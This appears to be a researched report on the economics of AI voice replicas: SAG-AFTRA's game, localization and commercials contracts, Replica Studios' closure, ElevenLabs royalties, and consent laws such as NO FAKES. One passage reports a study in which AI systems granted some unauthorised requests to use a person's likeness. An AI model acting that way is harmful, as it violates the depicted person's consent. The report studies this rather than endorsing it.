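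English dubs of foreign games were an obvious gap, since a Japanese or Chinese developer can record English in several countries. In November 2024 the union introduced a contract for games first written in another language and owned abroad. The session rate for 2025 was $1,102, and the developer pays 50% more to buy out later reuse of the recording. An actor may voice up to 12 characters in a four-hour session, compared with three under the main contract, so each voice costs as little as $138 with the buyout, compared with $367. The buyout covers only human recordings, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Independent Interactive Localization Agreement Wage Table*, and the developer must pay separately for anything a digital replica generates.

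This contract could have suited a game such as *Zenless Zone Zero*, whose actors wanted the contract's AI protections. But a foreign company signs only if it values union actors enough to accept the terms, and recasting costs little where plenty of non-union or British actors can do the job.

In March 2025 the union added waivers for student projects and for game jams, events at which developers build a game in a few days. In November 2026 it introduced a contract for demos, trailers and playable prototypes that developers make only to attract funding, as Kerr (2026) describes in *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels*. Developers can now fill such prototypes with synthetic voices for almost nothing. If a prototype with synthetic voices wins funding, the game's budget may include no money for actors, so a union that waits for full production may act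 too late.

The union's contract with Replica Studios, a voice company, followed the same reasoning. SAG-AFTRA described the contract's protections as the ones it was seeking for games. All these agreements are meant to make covered work cheaper or easier to buy. They cannot raise the cost of alternatives outside the contract, and a developer that wants an invented voice does not need any of them.

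### What studios have done since

Companies report their use of a replica to the performer but have no duty to publish it, so much of that use is not public. The union plans to use these reports to find companies that break the rules, according to Slator. There may be few reports so far, because under the May offer the terms took effect about three months after ratification, and large games take years to make. Most games that began recording under the new rules are still in production.

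The lawyers at Davis+Gilbert expect producers to use AI more, and they single out independently created replicas, whose price is negotiable, as a possible saving. Doing so would use the gap in the price floor that the film contract closed a year later. For a famous actor the gap hardly matters. In May 2025, while the strike continued, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that talked with players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice, with the agreement of the late actor's family. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the federal labour board, arguing that an Epic subsidiary had replaced union work without bargaining. The new minimum for such a character, about $8,770 before bonuses, is trivial for a game of that size, but it will matter to an unknown actor whose voice a company would otherwise have licensed for a few hundred dollars.

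The dispute also reached France. JikGuard's *SAG-AFTRA members ratify new interactive media contract* (2025) reports that, at the time of ratification, the French cast of Electronic Arts' *Apex Legends* quit after the company asked them to sign a document on AI use of their recordings. Electronic Arts had bargained over AI with its American actors for almost three years, but the resulting contract did not protect its French actors. Their only leverage was to leave, and French players would lose voices they knew.

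Working outside the contract, the Swedish studio Embark released *ARC Raiders* in October 2025 with synthetic speech built from recordings of hired actors who had agreed to this. Eurogamer's reviewer gave the game two stars out of five and objected strongly to the voices. The game sold more than ten million copies in under three months. Players may have disliked the voices, but not enough to stop buying the game, so a publisher has little to fear from its customers if it uses software instead of a union session for short functional lines.

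## Licensed AI voices: Replica Studios, Narrativ and advertising

Embark hired the actors for *ARC Raiders* and generated the synthetic speech itself. A studio can also buy AI voices from a specialist company, and since January 2024 SAG-AFTRA has signed agreements that let several such companies sell copies of its members' voices at set minimum prices. The film and game contracts bind studios that can also hire live actors, but a voice company earns money only if customers choose its voices over cheaper ones. A cost it can't pass on therefore soon reduces its sales or profits.

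The first agreement was with Replica Studios, a Brisbane company that had worked with game developers including Crytek and Hangar 13. According to Game Developer, the union called it an experimental one-year deal and acknowledged that its terms would inform the talks with the large game companies. The deal set a price of one session fee for every 300 lines, which later went into the game contract.

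### Prices in the Replica contract

The agreement set its prices as multiples of the game contract's session minimum, then $956.75 for four hours. The multiples in the table come from *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), a set of slides from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA).

| What the actor is paid for | Multiple of scale | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour session to record the voice | 1 | $956.75 |
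| Six-hour session to record the voice | 2 | $1,913.50 |
| Building the voice from existing recordings | 1 | $956.75 |
| Unlimited scratch dialogue for two years | 2 | $1,913.50 |
| A third year of scratch dialogue | 1 | $956.75 |
| Each 300 lines, or 3,000 words, in a released game | 1 | $956.75 |

The recording fee covered only building the voice and did not give any customer the right to use it. Scratch dialogue is temporary speech that developers put into an unfinished game to test scenes and timing. When the game came out, the actor earned a fee for every 300 lines, plus the bonuses they would have earned for live sessions.

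Actors consented to one game at a time. Before deciding, they learned the game's name or code name, its genre, the expected number of lines and whether the character would swear or appear in sexual scenes. If an actor died, the right to consent passed to the estate.

Replica also took on duties that cost it money but did not involve paying performers. It was responsible if a customer broke the rules, it had to give the union the information needed to check compliance, and it had to try to develop a way to track each replica's use.

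### A 3,000-line role

As under the later game contract, an actor would earn the same for 3,000 lines spoken by a replica as for ten live sessions of 300 lines, $9,568 before bonuses and benefit contributions. The developer could therefore save only on recording costs.

The table gives four cost estimates for the role. They assume that a studio, an engineer and a director together cost $250 an hour, and that staff spend $2,000 worth of time choosing and correcting generated lines. The outside voice comes from the public library of ElevenLabs, Replica's best-funded rival. ElevenLabs pays the voice's owner a default royalty of about $0.03 per 1,000 characters. The example includes $200 for a year's subscription, roughly what one customer reported paying.

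| How the developer gets 3,000 lines | Performer's pay | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live actor, 300 lines a session | $9,568 | $10,000 | $19,568 |
| Live actor, 600 lines a session | $4,784 | $5,000 | $9,784 |
| Licensed replica | $9,568 | $2,000 | $11,568, plus Replica's charge |
| Voice from the ElevenLabs library | $5, out of the subscription | $2,200 | $2,200 |

Replica Studios could charge up to $8,000 for its service before a slow live recording became cheaper. If the actor could record 600 lines in a session, the digital replica would cost more than live recording even if Replica Studios charged nothing. The licensed replica costs at least $9,368 more than the library voice. A developer would pay that much extra only for a better performance, a particular actor, or greater confidence that nobody would sue.

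Shreyas Nivas, Replica's chief executive, told GamesBeat that for small game makers "hiring voice actors doesn't scale from a cost and a time perspective". Under the union contract, developers still paid almost as much for the actor, so Replica's union voices mainly saved them time. A developer that rewrote a scene shortly before release could generate the new lines that day instead of rebooking an actor and a studio.

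The two-year licensing fee of $1,913.50 was even harder to justify for scratch dialogue, which players would never hear and any cheap voice could supply.

### Why Replica closed

Replica shut down on 30 June 2025, less than eighteen months after the agreement. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reports that the company blamed a competitive environment for startups and its failure to become profitable. It had also struggled to raise money and was looking for a buyer.

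The direct costs of paying actors were small, so they are unlikely to explain Replica's failure. Recording 100 union voices for four hours each would have cost $95,675, less than 4% of the $2.5 million in early funding reported in Speech Technology's *Replica Studios Leverages $2.5 Million Seed Round to Grow Voice-Enabled AI*. The much larger fees for released games came due only when a customer licensed a voice, so Replica could cover them from what that customer paid.

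The fees could still have hurt Replica by driving customers to cheaper voices. Nivas told Fortune (2024) that some competitors trained their systems on voices taken from the internet without permission, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. A competitor that pays nothing for its recordings can charge less.

Rivals' scale is a stronger explanation. ElevenLabs raised $180 million in January 2025, according to Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026). That was 72 times Replica's early funding. By September 2026, large business customers provided 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue, and many of them bought software that talks to their own customers and staff, which ElevenLabs (2026) describes as the main source of its growth. ElevenLabs could spread the cost of better speech models over call centres and insurers, while Replica sold mainly to people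 making games, films and training courses.

In *Replica Studios shut down*, a discussion on an animators' forum, one user complained that Replica had moved to a very expensive subscription and that its voices could no longer compete on quality. Others recommended ElevenLabs. These users were mostly hobbyists with little need for a union licence, so their complaints were more about the product than the actors' fees.

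The game strike probably hurt Replica as well, because many of the customers best able to afford union voices could not buy them. For nearly eleven of Replica's last eighteen months, union members could not authorise the struck companies to use their voices. Those companies included Take-Two, which owns Hangar 13, a studio Replica had worked with.

Competition and the strike could each have seriously damaged Replica even if there had been no licensing fee. The union's prices probably reduced sales of union voices further, since the alternative was much cheaper. Replica never published the sales figures for union and other voices that would show by how much.

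Replica's investors lost money, and its staff, who numbered about ten when GamesBeat interviewed Nivas, lost their jobs. Actors lost a possible source of fees but kept some control over their voices, because the agreement required Replica to delete each replica when the project or contract ended. That rule also made the company less valuable to a buyer, because the buyer could not have acquired a permanent library of union voices.

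### Narrativ and Ethovox

Narrativ, which signed with the union in August 2024, runs an online marketplace where advertisers hire copies of performers' voices for digital audio advertisements. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the advertiser names the product and sends the script, and the performer can accept, refuse or ask for more money. Performers set their own minimum rates, which can't be lower than those in the union's contract for audio commercials. They pay nothing to join, and Narrativ must delete their replicas and recordings if they leave.

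A Narrativ performer can refuse an advertisement without giving up a live job, unlike a film actor who has to accept a replica clause to get a part. The marketplace has no reason to offer performers less pay in exchange for the right to approve each script. But approval takes time, and an advertiser that wants a hundred versions by the evening may not wait.

The union covers such versions with a separate waiver for audio commercials that change with the time of day or the listener. In SAG-AFTRA's example from an earlier version of the waiver, a performer records a coffee advertisement for $550, and a replica then changes the greeting for different times of day. The greetings together add half a session fee, or $275, and 13 weeks of digital use adds $605. The advertiser pays $1,430 whether the software makes three greetings or three hundred. Few advertisers would have paid an actor to record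 three hundred, so much of this is new income for performers rather than a replacement for live sessions.

The current waiver, *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026) from the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers, requires one session fee for each whole commercial the replica generates. The fee applies wherever the recordings used to build the replica came from, so an advertiser can't avoid the minimum by using non-union recordings, as a game company still can for ordinary dialogue.

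Ethovox, a company founded by voice actors, signed with the union in October 2024. It planned to use recordings by consenting performers to build a foundation model, a general speech system that can produce many voices. Performers were to receive session fees and then a share of the revenue for as long as the model was in use.

Under a revenue share, unlike a fixed fee, performers bear part of every fall in the price of AI voices. Suppose competition pushes the price of a 3,000-line role down to $200 and performers receive 20% of it. They earn $40, and their share gives the customer no reason to leave. With a fixed fee of $9,568, they would earn far more from each customer who stayed, but probably few would, and each one who left would mean a lost sale for the seller and a lost booking for the performers.

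### What licensed voices have earned

Neither Narrativ nor Ethovox seems to have published how many performers joined or what they earned. The best figures come from ElevenLabs, which has no such contract with the union. The company reported on its blog that voice owners had earned over $22 million by about May 2026, twice the total six months earlier, and that more than 10,400 people were earning.

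If all of them had been there for the whole six months, they would have averaged about $1,060 each, a little more than one union game session at the old rate. A few popular voices probably earned much more and most much less. At the default royalty, a voice has to speak nearly 32 million characters, or about 590 hours, to earn the $956.75 that a union actor's replica earns for 300 lines.

The payments are also small compared with the company's revenue. Voice owners earned about $11 million in those six months, a rate of $22 million a year. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million by November 2026. The royalties are about 3% of that, which understates their share because revenue was lower in the spring. Much of the revenue has nothing to do with library voices, but the library shows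 what voice owners accept without a minimum price. Thousands of people have agreed to license their voices for a tiny royalty, so an owner who asked for the union's price would lose nearly every customer to someone else.

### The 2025 commercials contracts

Advertisers agreed in their April 2025 contracts with SAG-AFTRA to raise basic pay by 5%, 4% and 3%, which compounds to 12.5%. SAG-AFTRA valued the whole deal at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefit contributions over three years. The AI protections account for only part of that total, which also includes pay rises, higher streaming fees and pension money.

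An advertiser must get a performer's consent before creating a replica and can't train AI on the performer's data without permission. If a replica does work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the performer earns one and a half session fees for each commercial, plus the usual payments for holding and showing it. The advertiser can count one of those session fees towards the payments for showing the commercial, according to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, whose lawyers negotiated for the advertisers.

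The consent can cover commercials not yet planned in detail, if they are for the same advertiser and product line and production starts within the original commercial's maximum period of use. The same deal lengthened that period to 24 months. A performer may therefore consent once to two years of follow-up commercials, but still earns a fee for each.

The contracts also require an advertiser to pay one and a half session fees when a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera. The advertiser owes pension and health contributions too, based partly on the use payments a human would have earned. The money presumably goes to the union's benefit plans, since no performer did the work. Film studios rejected a similar charge, the "Tilly tax", a year later.

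An example suggests that synthetics keep part of their financial advantage under these provisions, although the union says the provisions remove it. The table shows the cost of one on-camera role in a commercial that runs online for a year. It uses the session rate of $855.20 in *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Payment Structure*, an online guide, and about $3,700 for a year's use. It leaves out benefit contributions, which would be similar for the live actor, the replica and the synthetic in a mixed cast, and assumes that a live actor's session fee also counts towards use.

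| Who plays the role | Payment |
|---|---|
| Live actor | $3,700 |
| Replica of an actor | $4,130 |
| Synthetic, with a human principal on camera | $1,280 |
| Synthetic, in a commercial with no human performers | No set amount |

The replica costs $430 more than the live actor, so an advertiser gains only if it saves more than that on the shoot. The synthetic performer in a mixed cast saves the advertiser about $2,400 because there are no use fees to pay. For a commercial made entirely with synthetic performers, the two sides negotiate over a contribution, "if any", to the benefit plans.

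That last rule could work against the remaining human actor. Suppose an advertiser uses one live actor and one synthetic, for a total of $4,980. Replacing the live actor with a second synthetic would remove both the actor's $3,700 and the fixed charge of $1,280. The union could demand a large contribution, but the advertiser would owe no set amount when those talks began. Viewers may still prefer a real face, and New York's disclosure law makes the substitution more visible in that state.

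### Who pays for an AI commercial

The advertiser pays first, and its customers are unlikely to notice. An extra $430 for a replica is about 0.02% of a $2 million campaign. It is a fixed cost, like an actor's fee for a game, so the advertiser's owners bear it unless the company cuts something else.

Performers may have paid for part of the deal. The contracts kept payments for national network television (Class A) and all existing cable rates at their 2022 levels. American consumer prices rose by about 11% between spring 2022 and spring 2025, so those payments lost about a tenth of their value before the new contracts began. Fees for a year of streaming use, however, rose by up to a third.

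A performer whose commercials still run on network television could therefore have lost income while a colleague in streaming commercials gained. Advertisers had good reason to resist higher television rates as viewers moved to streaming, so the freeze may not have been a trade for the AI terms. The contracts alone can't show whether it was.

Advertisers contribute 23.5% of performers' pay to pension and health plans, or 19.95% if they authorise the Joint Policy Committee to represent them. The lower rate saves them $355 on every $10,000 of pay. It gives companies a reason to stay in the bargaining system, where the AI rules apply, but the benefit plans receive less money.

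Companies outside the system can hire non-union performers and negotiate replica terms with each of them. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors about such work. Very few had union protection or a lawyer. The actors found jobs on sites such as Voice123 and Amazon's audiobook marketplace ACX, on social media and, in a few cases, through agents. Some clients on these sites are anonymous, so an actor can't always tell an audition from an attempt to collect recordings for a speech system.

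One actor's agent asked a client connected with television stations to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI. The client refused, and the actor turned the job down. The actor bore the full cost of this protection by losing the booking, while the union's commercial performers get the protection by contract. The client probably filled the job with someone who didn't ask.

Non-union performers may also gain work if advertisers leave the union contracts because of their cost. The AI charges alone give advertisers little reason to leave, since an advertiser that never uses a replica or a synthetic doesn't owe them.

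### The loss of work to cheap voices

Voice actors were losing work to AI before most of these protections took effect, and in jobs that none of the protections cover. The broadest evidence is a 2026 survey by their association, in which 21% of voice actors said they had knowingly lost jobs to synthetic voices, though the respondents were not a random sample.

Clients seem to have moved small jobs to AI first. Lisa Ristau, who closed Impressive Talent, a voiceover agency with a long record of political advertising, said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame* that more and more clients were using AI for demos, the rough versions of advertisements, which are equivalent to scratch dialogue. She also blamed steadily falling pay for voice and on-camera work and very late payments, so AI was only one cause. An agency that depends on many small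 bookings can fail even if its clients still want humans for the finished advertisement.

The animators who discussed Replica's closure described the lowest-paid voice work. Before AI voices became realistic, one had paid voice actors on Fiverr, a freelance site, $10 to $20 for a production. He or she now often used AI because it was instant and easy to adjust. Another still preferred humans, and had received more than 100 auditions for each of several roles that paid $20. When so many actors compete for such low-paid work, those without a minimum rate have almost no power to charge extra for a right over their voice.

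The gap in cost can be large for audiobooks. A ten-hour book has roughly 540,000 characters, so at the ElevenLabs default royalty the owner of the voice would earn about $16. A human narrator who charges $250 for each finished hour would earn $2,500, as much as the voice's owner would earn from about 154 such books. This gap gives publishers a reason to switch, but the figures don't measure how many have. Good evidence on narrators' rates and bookings is scarce, partly because many narrators work alone for many small clients.

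Narrators also helped build the technology. Sharma and colleagues point out that LibriSpeech, a dataset behind early advances in speech recognition, came from volunteers' recordings of public-domain books. The volunteers received nothing when companies used the dataset commercially, and the professionals who now compete with AI speech had no part in the decision.

### How cheaply firms replace freelancers

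*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) measured how companies' spending on freelancers changed as they adopted AI. Stevens works for Ramp, an American company whose cards and invoice software businesses use to pay their suppliers, so the study could track what the same firms spent on both freelancers and AI. It covers 2021 to 2025 and includes only firms that were already buying work on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022.

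The freelance sites' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the freelance sites in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for other purposes. To isolate the spending that replaced freelancers, Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on the sites before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Compared with the least reliant firms, the most reliant cut their freelance share by 15 percentage points and raised their AI share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that for each dollar the most reliant firms stopped spending on freelancers, they spent 3 cents more on AI. The next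 most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

The 3-cent figure is imprecise. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving in the paper's summary implies 4 or 5 cents. The 30-cent estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. Stevens suggests that the true figure is probably between the two.

Some of the fall in freelance spending may have had nothing to do with AI. The most reliant firms were already spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, as Stevens acknowledges. When firms are selected for high spending at a particular time, their spending often falls back towards normal, for example when a large project ends. Some firms may also have hired their favourite freelancers directly, which would also appear as a fall in this data. Stevens couldn't see what firms spent on engineers to run the AI systems, so the real cost of replacement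 is higher.

The study does not cover voice work separately, and it leaves out companies such as ElevenLabs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mainly text and programming tools, which compete most directly with freelance writers and programmers. Stevens cites research showing that demand for writing and translation on freelance sites fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew. Voice acting is probably more like translation than chatbot building, since the software delivers a finished product.

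Savings appear similar for the 3,000-line role. Including staff time, the library voice costs 11 cents for every dollar of the slower live recording. The licensed replica costs 59 cents before Replica's charge, and 49 of those cents go to the actor. A licensed voice that saves 41% would have little appeal for a company that replaces freelancers to save 70% to 97% of their cost.

Measuring what the union's AI terms did to employment requires subtracting this trend. Comparing union and non-union voice work could do so, because AI competes with both, but it would overstate the contract's effect if work moved from the union side to the non-union side. Suppose each side had 1,000 sessions a year, AI reduced both to 700, and the union's prices then moved 50 sessions from union to non-union actors. The gap would be 100 sessions, 650 against 750, although union actors had lost only 50 to the contract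 and performers as a whole had lost none to it.

Counting both sides' sessions would avoid this mistake. The union's benefit plans could count one side's sessions from their contribution records. Payment records like Ramp's could show what advertisers and studios spent on non-union actors and on voice software.

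## Consent and disclosure laws: New York, California and beyond

A narrator who records audiobooks without a union contract doesn't receive union replica fees. Several legislatures have passed laws that apply whether or not a performer belongs to a union. Most of these laws require consent before anyone uses a replica, one requires a label on synthetic performers, and none sets a minimum price. The table lists the main laws, along with a federal bill that has not passed into law.

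| Law | Who it protects | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California contract rules, since January 2025 | Anyone who sells personal or professional services | Describe how the replica will be used, or deal with a performer who has a lawyer or union | The replica clause is void |
| California rule on dead performers, since January 2025 | People whose identity had commercial value when they died, for 70 years | Get the heirs' consent before using a replica in a film, programme or recording | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater |
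| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, since July 2024 | Everyone | Do not knowingly publish an unauthorised copy of a voice or likeness, or supply a tool made mainly for that | Damages, profits and court orders; also a misdemeanour |
| New York disclosure law, since June 2026 | Viewers, and indirectly live performers | Label synthetic performers in advertisements | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
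| Denmark's copyright change, announced in 2025 | Everyone | Get consent before sharing a realistic imitation | Removal and compensation |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | Everyone, living or dead | Get consent before publishing a replica; platforms remove copies when notified | Damages, highest for platforms that ignore notices |

### What the consent laws require

The contract rules target standard clauses that performers sign without noticing. *AB 2602* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, quotes a clause that took a performer's real or simulated voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity", for no extra pay. Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024), who wrote the bill, said that union actors might now have safeguards in their contract but others, such as voice actors, did not.

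New York's rule, in New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), is nearly identical to California's, in Public.law's *Labor Code section 927*. A clause is void only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the replica does work that the performer would otherwise have done in person;
- the contract has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
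- the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that deals with replicas.

A company can therefore keep a clause enforceable by fixing either of the last two problems. It can describe the uses specifically if the actor has no lawyer, or keep a vague description if the actor has one. The law firm Perkins Coie reads California's wording this way, but others, including the Assembly committee in its analysis, take it to require both a specific description and representation. Until a court settles the question, a cautious company will make sure it has both, while others will hire actors without lawyers and rely on a detailed description.

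Neither law imposes a fine. The company loses its contractual permission to use the replica, and the performer then has to sue under some other law. California's older right of publicity, which covers products and advertising, guarantees a winner only $750 plus any profits from the use. California's contract rule also does not affect exclusivity terms, so a singer could have a record label's replica clause struck out and still be unable to license a replica to anyone else.

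California's rule on dead performers closed a gap that actors had complained about for 25 years. In 1999, Fred Astaire's widow and the Screen Actors Guild asked legislators to stop companies from digitally altering dead stars without permission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836* (2024). The film studios objected that this would hold back new technology, and the legislature dropped the idea. The new rule pays heirs, but it may help living actors more. SAG-AFTRA argued that living actors would otherwise compete in a market full of "digital clones of the deceased", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024). A producer who has to pay an estate saves less money by replacing a living actor with a dead star.

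Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act extended an older right over names and pictures to cover voices. It also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The Danish government's plan would let people demand that platforms take down realistic imitations of them, except for parody and satire. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 news report in describing Denmark as the only country to have changed its copyright law for this purpose.

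NO FAKES would create a similar right nationwide. According to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate six days later. The committee text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would bar people from selling the right outright while alive. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the uses. A licence for a child would last at most five years and need a court's approval. These licence rules would not apply where a union contract already covers replicas. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it publicly could renew it for up to 70.

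The ten-year limit would help an actor who signs for little money at 22 and is famous at 32, because the company would have to bargain again. A company that expects this will pay a little less at the start. It could also keep using whatever it had already made under the old licence.

### Ten interchangeable actors and one star

A right to refuse is worth only as much as the refusal costs the other side. Suppose a company wants to clone one voice for its training videos, and would lose $2,000 in value by using an invented voice instead. Ten non-union actors would do equally well, and the lowest fees they would accept run from $50 to $500 in steps of $50. The company can have them bid against each other until only the actor with the lowest minimum is left, at a fee just under the $100 that the next actor would accept.

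A game publisher wants to clone the voice of a returning hero. Players would notice a different voice, so the publisher expects to lose $50,000 in sales if it uses a substitute. The star who created the role would accept $5,000. The fee will fall between those figures, and the table uses the midpoint.

| | Ten interchangeable actors | One star |
|---|---|---|
| What the company would lose without the voice | $2,000 | $50,000 |
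| Fee if the law requires consent but sets no price | Just under $100, to one actor | $27,500 |
| Company's gain after paying the fee | About $1,900 | $22,500 |
| Fee with a union-style minimum of $957 | $957, to one actor | $27,500 |

The consent right gives the star more than half of what the voice is worth, and gives the ten actors together about 5%. If the actor most willing to accept refuses on principle, the fee rises only to just under $150, and another actor gets it. Nine of the ten would have to refuse before the remaining one could bargain as the star does. A price floor has the same effect as nine refusals, unless it is higher than the $2,000 the company would lose by switching to the invented voice.

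The ten actors can also end up worse off as a group, even if the company copies a voice only with permission. Suppose it used to book each of them for one $600 session a year, and a single clone can do all ten jobs. An actor who turns down the $100 still loses the session because another will accept, so it makes sense for each of them to say yes. Together they lose $6,000 a year, and one of them receives $100. The law protects the actor whose voice the company copies, but the other nine have no say.

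Actors who work as independent contractors could face an antitrust claim if they agree on a price among themselves. A union that bargains with employers is generally exempt, which is one reason price floors have come from unions.

Stars whose contracts already barred copying should gain less from the new laws than performers whom audiences recognise but who never had a good lawyer, such as the voice of a popular podcast or a long-running regional advertisement. An unknown actor may have trouble even proving that a replica exists. California's contract rule covers a copy that is "readily identifiable" as the performer, while New York's test is whether an ordinary person could easily tell the copy from the real voice, which does not require anyone to have heard of the actor.

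### Contracts, records and clearance

Complying with these laws costs money that no performer receives. A producer has to write the description of uses, keep signed permissions, check that each use fits them and get legal advice on doubtful cases. Much of this cost is fixed. If a lawyer charges $3,000 for a set of contract terms, a studio hiring 1,000 performers pays $3 for each, while a small producer hiring five pays $600 for each.

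Large studios have a further advantage, because a union contract that covers replicas already satisfies the California and New York contract rules. The new work falls mainly on producers who hire outside the union. That narrows the cost gap between union and non-union hiring, giving producers slightly less reason to avoid the union. The small producer can't easily recover the $600 from the actor, since competition has already pushed the fee close to the least that anyone would accept, but it can switch to an invented voice, which needs no permission.

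*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) lists the controls that a company needs if it takes consent seriously: checking each use against the licence, tracing each file's origin, telling viewers about the AI, matching payments to use, and stopping when the person withdraws permission. Software could make this cheaper. Ren tested five AI systems on requests to use one researcher's likeness, giving them a licence record each time. With a clear rule, the systems approved none of 300 unauthorised requests in the main test, but with no rule they complied with 12 of 75.

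Even with the rule, a record showing that the picture was AI-generated caused some errors. When no licence existed, the systems allowed none of 29 requests without such a record, 5 of 30 with one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the requester as owner of the image file. All of these errors involved the AI-made picture of the researcher, so some systems seem to have treated it as nobody's likeness. The test used one person's face and a few dozen runs per condition, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. A small producer that relied on such software would still carry the legal risk.

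Performers also bear some of the administrative burden. Hutiri and colleagues note that a single music track can have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and engineers, each with rights in it, and that keeping track of opt-outs is especially hard for individual creators. A California bill described in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1142* (2026) would put part of this burden on large platforms by requiring them to let users revoke replicas made with the platform's own tools.

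### Objections from studios, platforms and free-speech groups

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, first called California's contract bill an attempt to override the studios' recent deal with the actors' union. It also said the bill would interfere with ordinary post-production, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2024). Legislators borrowed wording from the union contract, such as "reasonably specific description", and the association became neutral. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would apply to past performances, so Kalra limited it to new performances from January 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* analysis listed no timely opposition and showed the recording industry's association in favour.

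These changes made the law cheaper to obey but lowered its standard. An earlier draft would have voided any clause that did not "clearly define and detail" every proposed use, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer.

The rule on dead performers caused a longer argument about free speech. The studios feared that families would sue to "muzzle filmmakers" who tell true stories about real people. The bill exempted news, satire and biography, but only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". The studios objected that filmmakers would have to win a constitutional argument before they could rely on an exemption. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to remove the First Amendment condition and to exempt documentaries and historical or biographical portrayals, including partly fictional ones, unless they falsely appear to be authentic recordings.

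Documentary makers still have to pay someone to confirm that an exemption applies. The minimum award of $10,000 is a minor expense for a studio but a tenth of the budget of a $100,000 documentary. An independent filmmaker may therefore cut a recreated voice that the law would have allowed, and the audience loses the scene.

Technology companies wanted narrower liability. CCIA (2024), a trade association for internet and computer companies, argued that the law should distinguish between the developer of an AI system, the business that applies it and the person who uses it. NO FAKES would partly do this by holding a toolmaker liable only if its product exists mainly to copy specific people without permission, or if the company promotes it for that. The maker of a general speech system would usually not be liable, and its customers would bear the cost of getting permission to use each voice.

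Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice or a court order. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, which summarizes last year's version of the bill, lists liability of $5,000 per work for individuals, $25,000 for platforms that tried in good faith to comply, and up to $750,000 for those that did not. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports the same $750,000 maximum for the 2026 bill.

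A platform that receives a complaint about a parody has little reason to defend it. Suppose the video earns the platform $2, and there is a 1% chance that a court would call it an unlawful replica and award $5,000. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $50, so the platform will remove it and the comedian will lose the audience. Trendacosta (2026) makes this kind of objection in *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and calls the bill another layer of internet censorship.

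The bill's sponsors reply that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". Their revised version lets a user contest a removal and exempts libraries, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). The 2025 version set damages of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. Contesting a removal takes time, though, and a joke about this week's news may be out of date by the time it is restored.

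At the committee vote, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns and Alex Padilla raised the issue of platforms' duties, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the first three thought their concerns could be resolved before a full vote. The bill would also override future state laws on the subject, which would save national producers from checking 50 sets of rules but stop states from adding stronger ones, such as a minimum fee.

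### Labels on synthetic performers

New York's disclosure law requires advertisers to label synthetic performers but, unlike a consent right, doesn't require them to get anyone's permission. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). Its effect on live actors depends on how much viewers dislike the label.

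Studies disagree on how disclosure labels affect advertisements. Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri and two colleagues combined laboratory tests with a field test. Advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than those made by human designers, but telling people that AI had made an advertisement reduced its effectiveness by nearly a third. Yahoo and the advertising group Publicis Media reported the opposite in 2024, finding that noticing an AI disclosure raised an advertisement's appeal by 47% and trust in the company by 96%. Yahoo sells advertising, and people who notice a label may differ from those who miss it, so the Lee result deserves more weight. Both studies covered AI-made advertisements in general, while New York's label is about the person on screen.

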